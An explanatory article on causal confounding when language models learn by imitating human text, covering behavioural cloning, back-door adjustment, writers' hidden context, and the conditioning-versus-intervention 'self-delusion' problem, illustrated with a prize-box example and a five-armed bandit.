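# Confounding in language models that learn by imitating human-written text

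## What are imitation learning and confounding?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from recordings of someone else acting. Engineers have used it to train self-driving cars, robot arms and helicopters. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, also first learns to write this way, by predicting existing text word by word. Confounding is a problem in statistics that arises when an unrecorded factor influences two recorded ones, so that one of them looks like a cause of the other, or like evidence about it.

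Confounding arises in imitation learning when the person being imitated knew something that the recording leaves out. For example, a driver slows down because of a radio warning about ice, but the car's log contains only the speed and camera images, not the radio broadcast. A program trained on the log can learn to slow down without learning why the driver did. When it later drives by itself, it may treat its own speed as evidence of the road's condition.

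### Learning from demonstrations

At each moment an actor faces a *state*, the situation as the record describes it, and picks an *action*. The world then moves to a new state. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. The *expert* is whoever produced the recordings, and each recorded sequence of states and actions is a *demonstration*. An expert need not be skilled. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, let the expert follow any policy and ask how closely a learner can match the expert's performance.

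In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. Imitation learning uses no reward, and that is much of its appeal, since it is much easier to show a robot how to grasp a cup than to write a formula that scores grasps correctly.

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning and the most widely used. It turns the demonstrations into a long list of questions with known answers: in this state, which action did the expert take? The learner adjusts its policy π to make the following loss as small as possible, where D is the set of recorded state-action pairs:

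$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

With natural logarithms, a policy that gave probability 0.9 to the expert's action adds about 0.11 to the loss for that pair. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The loss also favors matching the expert's frequencies. If the log contains ten approaches to the same bend, alike in every recorded respect, and the driver braked on seven of them, the loss is smallest when the policy brakes with probability 0.7. The policy therefore learns to reproduce the expert's habits in their original proportions, whether or not they were right.

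A well-known weakness of cloning is that small errors compound. One error takes the car to a part of the lane where the expert never drove, the demonstrations offer little guidance there, and the next error is larger. In the older analysis, the resulting shortfall could grow with the square of the number of steps. Foster and colleagues proved that it grows at most in proportion to the number of steps if the learner uses the logarithmic loss above, the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and a single policy that the learner can represent serves for every step. This drift is easy to confuse with confounding, because both make a cloned policy go wrong after deployment. But Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* that drift comes from the limited range of situations in the demonstrations and occurs even when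 the learner sees everything the expert saw.

### Next-token prediction as behavioural cloning

Language models work on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To read their training as behavioural cloning, take the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. In the sentence "The bridge was icy, so I walked", the state before the last word is "The bridge was icy, so I" and the writer's action is "walked". A model that gave "walked" a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0 to its loss. Summed over all the texts in the training set, with $a_h^i$ for the token at position h of text i and $z^i$ for any opening passage that the model receives without having to predict it, the loss is

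$$L(\pi) = -\sum_i \sum_h \log \pi(a_h^i \mid z^i, a_1^i, \dots, a_{h-1}^i)$$

Foster and colleagues show that the standard objective of language-model training is the cloning loss with the symbols renamed. Language modeling differs from driving in what happens after each action. A car's next state depends on physics, while the next state in text is the old text with one more token on the end. Anything unexpected has to arrive as words from someone else, such as the other party in a conversation.

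Developers train a language model in stages, and they do not use this loss in all of them:

- **Pre-training** applies it to an enormous, mixed body of text.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** applies the same loss to a much smaller set of written answers that show how the model should respond.
- **Reinforcement learning** has the model write answers of its own and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

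OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the classic example. *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how its developers first tuned GPT-3 on supervised instructions, then applied reinforcement learning with scores from a second model trained on people's preferences between answers. Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning are *off-policy*, meaning that the model learns from sequences it did not produce, while this kind of reinforcement learning is *on-policy*, meaning that the model learns from its own sequences.

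Practitioners often use the word "demonstration" only for the written answers used in fine-tuning. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, contrasts "demonstration data" with documents that resemble ordinary pre-training text. But models are trained on both with the same loss, so *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats both pre-training and supervised fine-tuning as imitation.

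### Confounding on an icy road

Ice-cream sales and violent crime rise and fall together because hot weather raises both. *The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) uses this example to separate two operations that ordinary language does not distinguish. *Conditioning* on low ice-cream sales means looking only at days when sales were low. Those days are mostly cold, so crime is low too. *Intervening* on ice-cream sales means forcing them down, say by closing every shop. This doesn't change the weather, so crime stays the same. Temperature is the confounder, the common cause that makes sales useful for predicting crime even though they don't affect it.

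The same distinction applies to a driver who knows more than an observer does. Vuorio and colleagues describe drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down for ice that nobody can see on the road. Some invented figures make the case exact. Suppose that there is ice on 20% of days, and that a driver who has heard the forecast goes fast on 95% of ice-free days and on 5% of icy ones. A hundred typical days then look like this:

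| | Icy | Ice-free | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver goes fast | 1 | 76 | 77 |
| Driver goes slowly | 19 | 4 | 23 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

An observer who has not heard the forecast sees this driver going fast. Only one of the 77 fast days is icy, so the chance of ice drops from 20% to 1/77, or about 1.3%. If the driver had been going slowly, it would have risen to 19/23, or about 83%. This is called conditioning, and the observer is right to do it because the driver's speed is evidence about the forecast.

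Now the observer gets into a car and, still without a forecast, puts a foot on the accelerator. The car is going fast, just as the other one was, but the chance of ice is still 20%. Nothing about the road influenced the choice of speed, so the speed contains no news about the road. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, writes an action imposed in this way as *do(x)*, which gives the two results different names:

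$$P(\text{ice} \mid \text{fast}) \approx 0.013 \qquad P(\text{ice} \mid do(\text{fast})) = 0.20$$

In a causal diagram, arrows run from causes to effects. The diagram for the informed driver has an arrow from ice to speed, because ice affects speed through the forecast. Intervening on speed deletes every arrow that points into it and leaves the others in place.

The table alone doesn't show which arrow to delete. The same hundred days could come from a world in which fast cars somehow melt the ice. In that world the arrow would run from speed to ice, the intervention would leave it in place, and pressing the accelerator would bring the chance of ice down to 1.3%. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) makes this point with a prize hidden in one of two boxes. Forcing the choice of box reveals nothing about the prize if the choice normally depends on where the prize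 is, but it determines the prize's location if the prize is put in whichever box is chosen. Deciding which way the arrow runs takes knowledge of how the world works, in this case that traffic doesn't affect whether roads freeze or thaw.

### The back-door adjustment formula

People usually want to know what an action will lead to. Suppose a fast car skids on half of all icy days and never on a dry road, and a slow car never skids. Only 1 in 77 of the informed driver's fast days is icy, so the car skids on about 0.65% of them (0.5 × 1/77). How often would a car skid if someone drove it fast every day, whatever the forecast?

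Two quantities stay the same under that intervention. Ice is as common as before, and a fast car on ice is as likely to skid as before, whoever decided on the speed. Only the dependence of speed on ice has gone. The answer is therefore the skid rate in each road condition, averaged according to how common each condition is on all days, instead of how common it is on the informed driver's fast days:

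$$P(\text{skid} \mid do(\text{fast})) = 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0 \times 0.8 = 0.10$$

Speeding looks like a risk of roughly one in 150 to someone who studies the informed driver, and it is a risk of one in ten for someone who copies the speed without the forecast. For an action X, an outcome Y and a confounder Z, the general rule is

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

Ordinary conditioning differs from this calculation only in using $P(z \mid x)$ in place of $P(z)$. An equivalent method reweights the records by dividing the number of fast days in each condition by the probability that the driver would go fast in that condition. The one icy day becomes 1/0.05 = 20 days and the 76 ice-free days become 76/0.95 = 80, which restores the original mixture of weather.

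The name "back-door adjustment" comes from the diagram, where two paths connect speed to skidding. One is the direct arrow from speed to skidding. The other goes through ice, which has arrows to both speed and skidding. This second path is called a back-door path because it starts with an arrow pointing into speed. According to Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, the formula holds when Z blocks every such path and contains nothing that X affects.

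The formula needs records of Z. Suppose the log records only speeds and skids, not ice. It then shows that the driver went fast on 77% of days and skidded on 0.65% of those. A world without ice would produce the same log if the driver picked a speed at random and any fast car had a 0.65% chance of skidding. Driving fast every day leads to skids on 10% of days in the icy world and on 0.65% in the other, but however many more logs of this kind we collected, we could not tell which world they came from. The effect is therefore not *identifiable* from the log. Pearl states the general principle that statistical methods alone can neither detect nor correct confounding, so somebody has to add an assumption about causes.

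A program that clones this driver from the same log, and decides afresh each morning, will learn to go fast on 77% of days, and so will go fast on 77% of the icy days, when the driver did so on 5%. One remedy is to let the program use the whole history of the drive, since earlier events may reveal the missing fact. *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022) gives the example of a stop sign that a car's sensors miss. If all the surrounding cars slow down for a few moments, the program can reasonably infer that it should too. A language model has access to the history from the start, because its state is the preceding text.

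### The hidden variable when the expert is a writer

Swamy lists scraped internet text alongside experienced drivers as a source of expert behaviour. Whether it belongs there is a separate question, but if it does, the counterpart of the forecast is whatever the writer had in mind or could see but did not write down. Ortega and colleagues call this θ and include in it the writer's intention, emotional state and any other information that the model cannot get from the text. For example, a restaurant critic has eaten the meal before writing the review. A crime novelist may know who the murderer is when writing the opening chapter, and that knowledge shapes both an alibi on page 12 and an arrest on page 300. Someone who answers a programming question on a forum may have run the code first, or may be guessing.

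In each case θ influences the words already written and also the words still to come, as ice influences both speed and skidding. For anyone who knew its possible values, the probability that the writer of a text t continues it with the word w would be an average over them:

$$P(w \mid t) = \sum_\theta P(w \mid t, \theta)\,P(\theta \mid t)$$

Nobody can list the values of θ for a real writer, and Ortega and colleagues allow that θ may be an "unknown unknown". Training avoids this difficulty by fitting the left-hand side directly, from the words alone. θ also differs from ice in that it can change partway through a text, which complicates the analogy with driving. Vuorio and colleagues assume that the hidden variable stays fixed throughout a demonstration. This is reasonable for the weather on one drive, but a novelist can change who the murderer is halfway through the book.

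## Does human-written text count as demonstrations by experts?

Text counts as a demonstration, in the imitation-learning sense, whenever somebody chose the words that the model learns to predict. Most writing, including bad writing, meets that condition. The text is also confounded if its writer had information that shaped the rest of it and that nobody could work out from the words so far. Whether this happens varies between texts, and often between one sentence and the next.

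### The case for treating writers as experts

Ortega and colleagues describe the web as full of the actions of other agents, "mostly people, but recently machines too". In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) likewise treat the people who wrote a language model's training text as experts who relied partly on information that the model cannot access.

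Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives a fuller account of how a text comes about. A person has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I to communicate something, and turns that intention into an utterance U. With ~ for "drawn at random from", the three steps are

$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}} \qquad I \sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid B, D) \qquad U \sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot \mid I)$$

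The training data contain only the utterances, U, but to predict the rest of a text well, a model has to estimate the beliefs and intentions behind its opening. Andreas's example is a text that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Few people believe this, but those who do probably have other unusual beliefs, and a good predictor takes that into account.

Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believed a set of statements A, another a different set B, and the third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without author labels, and trained a small network to predict them. A simple classifier could then tell which type of author had written a new article with 98% accuracy, using the network's internal state at the fifth token. Andreas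 also describes an experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million real Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit at a high or low value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote.

So models can infer hidden facts about a writer, at least when those facts show in almost every sentence, as a reviewer's disappointment does. But the text gives no hint of some other facts, such as a telephone number, until the writer states them.

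Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, gives a condition that separates such cases. The text so far is sufficient if, for anyone who has read it, the hidden circumstances make no further difference to the next word. With θ, t and w standing for the hidden context, the text and the next word as before, the condition is

$$P(w \mid t, \theta) = P(w \mid t)$$

Nearly every writer continues "Once upon a" with "time", so the condition holds almost exactly there. It fails completely after "My telephone number is", because different writers continue with different numbers. Many cases lie in between. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example of a document with the hidden context "friends in a bar", which makes "beer" or "wine" a more likely order than a three-course menu.

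### What writers have that the page lacks

Hidden context comes in several kinds:

| Kind | Text | What the writer had |
|---|---|---|
| Facts known | An obituary by an old colleague | Memories of the dead woman's career |
| Things perceived | Live commentary on a football match | A view of the pitch |
| Sources consulted | A popular history without footnotes | Letters from an archive |
| Work done off the page | "The total comes to 7,429" | Two sheets of calculations |
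| Intentions | The opening of a joke | The punch line |
| Knowledge of the reader | "Usual place, same time?" | A shared habit of meeting |

Work done off the page is unusual because the reader may already have all the facts. Anyone with the same figures could repeat the calculation, but a model has to produce the total immediately after the words "comes to" unless it first writes out the steps. A writer's knowledge of the reader shortens the text, because people leave out what the other person already knows.

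Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, measured how much this kind of omission costs. They start from the uncertainty about a speaker's meaning M that remains after hearing the utterance U, and use the situation C to divide it into two parts:

$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The left-hand side is the uncertainty about the meaning given only the words, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even for someone in the room, and the second is the uncertainty that being in the room would remove. In Mandarin, for example, a speaker can ask "Have chewing gum?" without a pronoun. If "you" and "she" are equally likely, the words alone leave one bit of uncertainty. Seeing whom the speaker is addressing removes it, so the whole bit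 belongs to the second term. Cheng and Cotterell prove that the uncertainty on the left limits how often any system can recover the meaning from the utterance alone, however much text it has trained on.

They tested the limit on 904,996 short lines from Chinese television subtitles, about a fifth of which leave out the pronoun. A simple rule, to use the pronoun if there is one and "I" otherwise, was right 85% of the time. Classifiers that used the internal states of six language and vision-language models did little better, and the theoretical ceiling was about 93%. In a second test, one player had described a colour to another while both looked at the same three colour chips. "Darkish red" was enough to identify the colour for a partner who could see the chips. Without the chips, the ceiling for estimating the colour to within a fixed tolerance was 70%.

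These limits apply to single utterances. Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as part of the situation, and a language model can usually read that conversation. A viewer with the whole script but no picture would guess many of the missing pronouns.

### Two speakers with separate knowledge

A conversation has two sources of hidden context. Suppose a customer calls a helpline about a broken router. The customer can see which lights are on, the technician can see the fault manual, and each person's words are evidence about what that person can see. Their responses to each other also reveal information. If the technician asks "Is the red one blinking?", she probably has a particular fault in mind.

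Pre-training on a transcript of this call teaches a model to predict both sides, and it may later play either. If it plays the technician, a real customer still describes the lights, and that description is as informative as it was in the transcript. But the technician's words are no longer based on a manual. If the model plays the customer, perhaps to train new staff, its description of the lights isn't based on any real lights.

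For this reason, Ortega and colleagues treat what the user types as observations and what the model generates as interventions. They conclude that a model would have to learn every token in both roles, because nobody can know in advance who will produce which part of a conversation. For three symbols with two possible values each, allowing both roles raises the number of different histories from 8 to 64.

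Fiction complicates matters further, because a page of a crime novel can look exactly like a page of a court transcript. The lawyer and the witness in the transcript really do know different things, whereas one author wrote both the detective's question and the suspect's evasive answer in the novel, and knew the truth behind each.

### Unreliable writers

Much of the internet is wrong, which the definition of an expert allows for, but this does make human-written text different from the icy road example. The driver's speed was good evidence of ice because the forecast was good. A writer's words are evidence of what the writer believes, and they are evidence about the world only as far as those beliefs are true.

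Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, argues that language models work well because people tend to write about what they know. Hydrologists write about water and entomologists write about insects, so a model that predicts the typical answer to a question will often give a specialist's answer. The same mechanism makes the model worse than the average person on topics where the people who write the most are the least accurate, which Cunningham suspects is true of conspiracy theories.

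A model may also learn to tell these groups apart. Andreas describes a test by Lin and colleagues that used questions whose most common answer online is wrong. Models answered about 38% of them truthfully after an ordinary prompt. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. The prompts didn't contain the facts in question and only changed what sort of writer the model had to predict.

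The confounding also remains when the writer's beliefs are false. Someone who thinks the moon landings were faked will write pages consistent with that belief, which makes the pages as strongly correlated with each other as a true belief would.

Andreas concedes that people produce some text without any particular intention to communicate, and that automated processes produce some too. No expert writes an automatic weather station's log, but the log is still confounded, because a passing storm affects both this hour's reading and the next.

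### Edited text and unlabelled observations

Unlike a driving log, a finished text does not record the writer's actions in the order they happened. Scientists often write the abstract last, and a novelist may go back and weaken the alibi on page 12 after drafting the arrest on page 300.

The training loss is still valid, because the probability of any text equals the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second token given the first, and so on, whatever order the writer worked in. But editing changes the causal diagram. In driving, arrows run only forward in time, while in the revised novel an arrow runs from page 300 back to page 12. To work out how the story would have continued after a different alibi, we need to know which passage the author wrote first, and the published book does not show this.

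Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, found a measurable difference between human and generated text. They had a model continue a human text for 32 tokens and then switched back to the original wording. The more strictly the model had picked its most likely token at each step, the harder it was to predict the first human token after the switch. Even random tokens made that token less hard to predict than the model's most likely ones did. Yuan and colleagues explain that a word in human text fits what comes before and after it, while a generated word has to fit only what comes before, because the model will write a continuation to suit it.

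Either revision or planning would explain this result. A speaker who knows how her sentence will end chooses words that fit the ending, even if she never corrects herself. The experiment therefore supports the idea that human words carry information about what comes later, but it doesn't show whether that information came from planning or revision.

Text also doesn't label which words record actions and which record observations, whereas a driving log keeps the driver's actions and the camera images in separate columns. In the sentence "We heated the sample to 80 °C and it turned blue," the chemist chose the temperature but only observed the colour. A model receives both as words by the same author, and, as Ortega and colleagues point out, a plain sequence predictor treats actions and observations alike. When it writes a lab report, it can therefore make up the observation "blue" as easily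 as it picks the temperature "80".

The software that runs a chatbot tracks which tokens came from the model and which from the user, although the training documents don't make this distinction. Ortega and colleagues expect confounding to do little harm where the observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden facts. For example, if a report already lists the chemicals, and they always turn blue when heated, the model can predict the colour correctly without observing the flask.

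### Predictors and imitators

A different objection accepts that people wrote the text but denies that a model trained on it is imitating them. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves, such as

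3599, 59, 61

The person who made the list picked 59 and 61 and multiplied them. A predictor sees 3599 first and has to find its factors. Factoring 3599 is manageable, but with primes of several hundred digits, factoring becomes vastly harder while multiplication is still quick. Yudkowsky's other examples include the results section of a scientific paper, where the writer reports an outcome that the predictor has to anticipate, and human mistakes, because predicting exactly which mistake somebody will make takes a great deal of skill even though making it takes none.

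Yudkowsky was arguing against the belief that models trained on human text can never learn more than its writers knew. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same argument. But Yudkowsky also wrote that these models have a harder task than being a human. In the replies to *GPTs are predictors not imitators* on LessWrong, a discussion forum, one critic called this comparison a type error. The critic argued that human brains also learn by predicting what they will sense, and that either task can be easy or impossible depending on how accurate the predictions must be. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws the same parallel with the brain. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only to rebut the supposed limit on what models can learn, and his critics largely agreed with him on that point.

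Others objected to the title, saying that a fact about the training task does not establish what kind of thing the trained model is. One commenter thought "predictor" was literally correct but "imitator" was more useful in practice, because it leads users to expect that a model will struggle with an algorithm unlike anything on the internet.

The choice of word matters less for confounding than the examples, most of which involve hidden context. The list-maker had the primes before writing the product, and the scientist had the result before writing the paper. Predicting the text is harder than writing it in these cases because the writer started with more information than the predictor has.

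When a predictor reads someone else's prime list, every product has two prime factors because the list-maker started from them. When it adds its own line, it has to write the product before it has any factors. If it writes 3597, it can't complete the line correctly, because 3597 has three prime factors (3 × 11 × 109). Yudkowsky is right that the loss rewards prediction, but a program that writes by sampling from its predictions is using them to imitate, without the factors the list-maker started from.

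### Context recorded in other documents

The cloned driver never hears a weather forecast. A language model is often better off, because what one document leaves out may be in another. For example, someone who answers a forum question with only "change the port and restart" is relying on a software manual that is probably in the training data too. This is the most important limit on the analogy between text and demonstrations, since the model can learn the hidden context as ordinary knowledge.

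Cunningham shows that a model can even answer questions that none of its sources could. In his example, each answer is a sum of three unknown quantities, some of them with a minus sign. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Ann has learned that a + b + c = 10 and a − b + c = 4, which tells her that b = 3. Ben has learned that a + b + c = 10 and a + b − c = 6, which tells him that c = 2. Neither can work out a − b − c, but a model trained on both their records can, since a must be 5 and the answer is therefore 0. This result depends on the sources writing down everything they observed. When people record only part of it, the model will generally do worse than they would on questions that the record leaves out.

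How much other documents help depends on where the missing information is. Take a restaurant review whose writer knows that the chef trained in Lyon, knows what the meal cost, and remembers how the soup tasted:

- The chef's training is missing from the page, but a newspaper profile in the corpus may mention it.
- The cost of the meal is missing from the whole corpus. It is on a receipt in the critic's desk, and a developer who obtained the receipt could add it.
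- The taste of the soup is missing from any record. The critic can describe it, but no further collecting of data will recover what the description leaves out.

Information in the corpus may not help the model if it can't connect that information to the right document. The profile of the restaurant's chef is of little use if the review doesn't name the restaurant. In Andreas's encyclopedia, the network learned from thousands of articles what types of author existed, but it could tell which type had written a particular article only from that article itself.

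*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, next-token training leads a model to represent approximately how probable each hidden concept is given the text, even when different concepts can produce the same text. These probabilities may still be split evenly between two concepts, leaving it uncertain which one produced the text.

Perfect training does not close this gap. In an example from Corielli, a source of binary digits either alternates strictly between 0 and 1 or tosses a fair coin each time. The digits have alternated so far. Suppose an ideal predictor assigns a probability of 0.8 to the strict rule. Its probability that the next digit continues the alternation is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the source is the coin, the true probability is 0.5. Further training on similar sequences would not change the prediction, because 0.9 is the correct probability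 given only the digits.

Ordinary documents can come close to either extreme. If a news article is followed by a summary that somebody wrote from the article alone, everything that the summary states is already on the page. The writer's choice of emphasis is still hidden, but little else is, and Corielli's condition nearly holds. (A summarizer who adds a remembered detail brings hidden context back in.)

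In a biography written from memory, the word after "She was born in Leeds in" depends on something that the biographer knows but that is not yet in the text. A model can learn the year if the subject was a prime minister, because thousands of other documents contain it. If she was the biographer's grandmother, the year may be in a parish register that nobody has scanned, and what she told the biographer on her last evening may exist only in the biographer's memory. A model learns to continue all of these sentences from the same kind of example, in which a writer who knows the missing word supplies it.

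## What goes wrong when a model takes its own words as evidence?

When a biographer writes "She was born in Leeds in 1931", readers have good reason to believe it, because the biographer knew the year. A language model that writes the same sentence about somebody's unrecorded grandmother has picked 1931 from a range of likely years, so the date isn't evidence of when she was born. But the model predicts the next words as if the biographer had supplied the date, so whatever usually goes with 1931, such as a wartime childhood, becomes more probable. Ortega and colleagues call this misuse of probabilities *self-delusion*. It doesn't require the model to have beliefs in the human sense, since a model's "belief" in something here means only the probability the model gives it.

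Ortega and Braun first described the error in two 2010 papers, *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* and *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, which were about machines that adapt to unfamiliar surroundings, not about language. The 2021 paper by Ortega and colleagues applied the idea to large sequence models, starting from a problem with only two possible actions.

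### The prize-or-frog problem

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from many recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

In every recording, the expert opens either box 1 or box 2 and finds a prize. As a predictor of the expert, the model is correct to give each box a probability of 1/2 and, once the expert has opened one, to predict a prize with certainty.

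Now the model has to open a box itself. It copies the expert's frequencies, which amounts to tossing a coin, and the coin picks box 1. If the model treats this choice as it treated the expert's, it again predicts a prize with certainty. In fact there is a frog in box 1 half the time:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{box 1}) = 1 \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid do(\text{box 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was because the expert knew, whereas the coin toss had no connection with the prize. The second figure comes from the back-door formula, with the arrangement of the boxes as the confounder. Opening box 1 yields a prize in one arrangement and a frog in the other. Each arrangement has a probability of 1/2, so the average probability of a prize is 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

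Suppose a frog jumps out. A model that conditioned on its own choice had given this outcome zero probability, so it can't use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs without dividing by zero. A model that treated its choice as an intervention learns that the prize is in box 2. *Thompson Sampling & Bayesian Control Rule*, an explanation on Ortega's website, concludes more generally that we should learn from the effects of our actions and not from the actions themselves.

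### The factor that separates the two posteriors

The probability of a hidden fact after taking the evidence into account is its *posterior* probability. Write θ for the hidden context, a for the action and o for the result. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each θ by the probability of the evidence under that θ, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. Ortega and colleagues set the two versions next to each other. With the sign ∝ ("is proportional to") standing in for the final division, they are

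$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta) \times P(a \mid \theta) \times P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta) \times P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The two calculations differ in one factor, $P(a \mid \theta)$, which is the probability that the expert would take action a in context θ. When the expert acts, the calculation should include this factor because the expert's choice reflects the context. When the model acts without knowing the context, its choice is equally probable in every context, so the calculation must omit the factor. The action still appears in $P(o \mid \theta, a)$, because a frog is informative only to someone who knows which box it came out of.

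Engineers had designed adaptive controllers for decades without running into this problem. Ortega and Braun explain that in standard control theory, a decision-maker calculates the best action and takes it. The theory contains no probability that a better-informed person would have taken that action, so nobody can include it by mistake. A model that acts by sampling from its predictions of an expert does contain this probability, because it learned to predict the expert.

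Ortega and colleagues also mention a parallel in the brain. The motor system sends the sensory system a copy of each command it issues, which lets the brain distinguish sensations the body caused from those with an outside source. Researchers have suggested that this is why people can't tickle themselves.

### The five-armed bandit

The expert with the boxes never makes a mistake, and one look is conclusive. Ortega and colleagues use a slot machine with five levers, called a *five-armed bandit*, to show what happens when the expert is imperfect and the results are noisy. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75, and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it with probability only 0.6, and pulls each of the other four with probability 0.1. The model is given all these probabilities but not which arm is best, so it starts by assigning each arm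 a 1/5 probability of being the best.

Say the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. It should now think less of arm 3. The calculation goes as follows:

| | If arm 3 is best | If a particular other arm is best |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability that the expert pulls arm 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Probability that arm 3 pays nothing | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Product of all three (conditioning) | 0.03 | 0.015 |
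| Product without the expert's factor (intervening) | 0.05 | 0.15 |

There are four other arms, so the posterior probabilities that arm 3 is best are

$$\text{conditioning: } \frac{0.03}{0.03 + 4 \times 0.015} = \frac{1}{3} \qquad \text{intervening: } \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 4 \times 0.15} = \frac{1}{13}$$

Under conditioning, losing has made the model more confident in arm 3. If it pulls the arm again and keeps losing, the two beliefs move further apart:

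| Failed pulls of arm 3 | Belief under conditioning | Belief under intervening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/13 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/37 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/109 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 1/325 |

The odds that arm 3 is best start at 1:4. The expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 when it is the best arm as when another arm is (0.6 against 0.1), so under conditioning the pull multiplies the odds by 6. A loss is only a third as likely if arm 3 is best (0.25 against 0.75), so it multiplies the odds by 1/3. Each losing pull therefore doubles the odds, from 1:4 to 2:4, then 4:4 and so on. Under intervening, the pull leaves the odds unchanged, so a losing pull cuts them to a third. A win would triple the odds under intervening and multiply them by 18 under conditioning.

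If p is the model's belief in arm 3, it pulls that arm next with probability 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p), which starts at 0.2. After two losses, the probability is 0.35 under conditioning and about 0.11 under intervening. Conditioning has made the model more likely to repeat a losing action simply because it has already taken it, which is known in imitation learning as *latching*.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) links latching to a well-known driving example. A human driver brakes for a hazard, the brake light comes on, and the driver keeps braking because the hazard is still there. A program trained on recordings of such driving may learn to brake whenever the brake light is on. The hazard is the hidden common cause of the light and the continued braking. Some earlier studies of this example included no hidden cause, but the paper shows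 that its framework can describe them as if they had one.

### Twenty rounds with each method

Ortega and colleagues printed six sample runs of twenty pulls each, three for each method, with the best arm labelled 1. In the first run under conditioning, the model pulled arm 3, then arm 4, then arm 3 for the remaining 18 rounds, even though arm 3 paid out on only 5 of its 19 pulls. In another, it settled mainly on arm 2. In the third, it switched between arms 1 and 2 before staying with arm 1 from the sixth round on, so a model can also latch onto the best arm by luck. Under intervening, the model tried more arms early on, and in each run it chose arm 1 on at least eight of the last ten pulls.

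The printed streaks are longer than the stated probabilities would normally produce. The model averages over what the expert would do, and the expert never pulls any arm with probability above 0.6, so the model can't either. Eighteen identical pulls in a row would have a probability of at most about one in 10,000. The runs are best read as illustrations of the tendency, not as a measure of its strength.

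The stated probabilities do imply, however, that a false conviction tends to last. Suppose the model conditions on its own pulls and has become almost certain that arm 3 is best, when arm 1 really is. In ten typical rounds it pulls arm 3 six times, arm 1 once, and the other arms three times. Each pull of arm 3 multiplies the odds that arm 3 rather than arm 1 is best by 6, and the pull of arm 1 divides them by 6. The model's own choices therefore raise the odds by a factor of 6⁵, or about 7,800. The payouts typically lower the odds by a factor of only about 47, so the odds in favour of the wrong arm still grow about 170-fold over the ten rounds.

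The model wins about 30% of rounds, compared with 55% for the expert. If it started with the same mistaken belief but didn't treat its own choices as evidence, the payouts would gradually correct that belief.

### The conditional policy and the interventional policy

Vuorio and colleagues give names to the two ways of acting. Both policies average over what the expert would do in each possible context:

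$$\pi(a \mid \text{history}) = \sum_\theta \pi_{\text{exp}}(a \mid s, \theta)\,w(\theta)$$

Here s is the current state, $\pi_{\text{exp}}$ is the expert's policy, and the weight w(θ) is the model's belief in context θ. The *conditional policy* and the *interventional policy* use different weights:

$$w_{\text{cond}}(\theta) \propto P(\theta) \times \prod_t \pi_{\text{exp}}(a_t \mid s_t, \theta) \times P(s_{t+1} \mid \theta, s_t, a_t)$$

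$$w_{\text{int}}(\theta) \propto P(\theta) \times \prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid \theta, s_t, a_t)$$

The products run over all past steps. In the bandit, the first contains the pulls and the payouts, and the second contains only the payouts.

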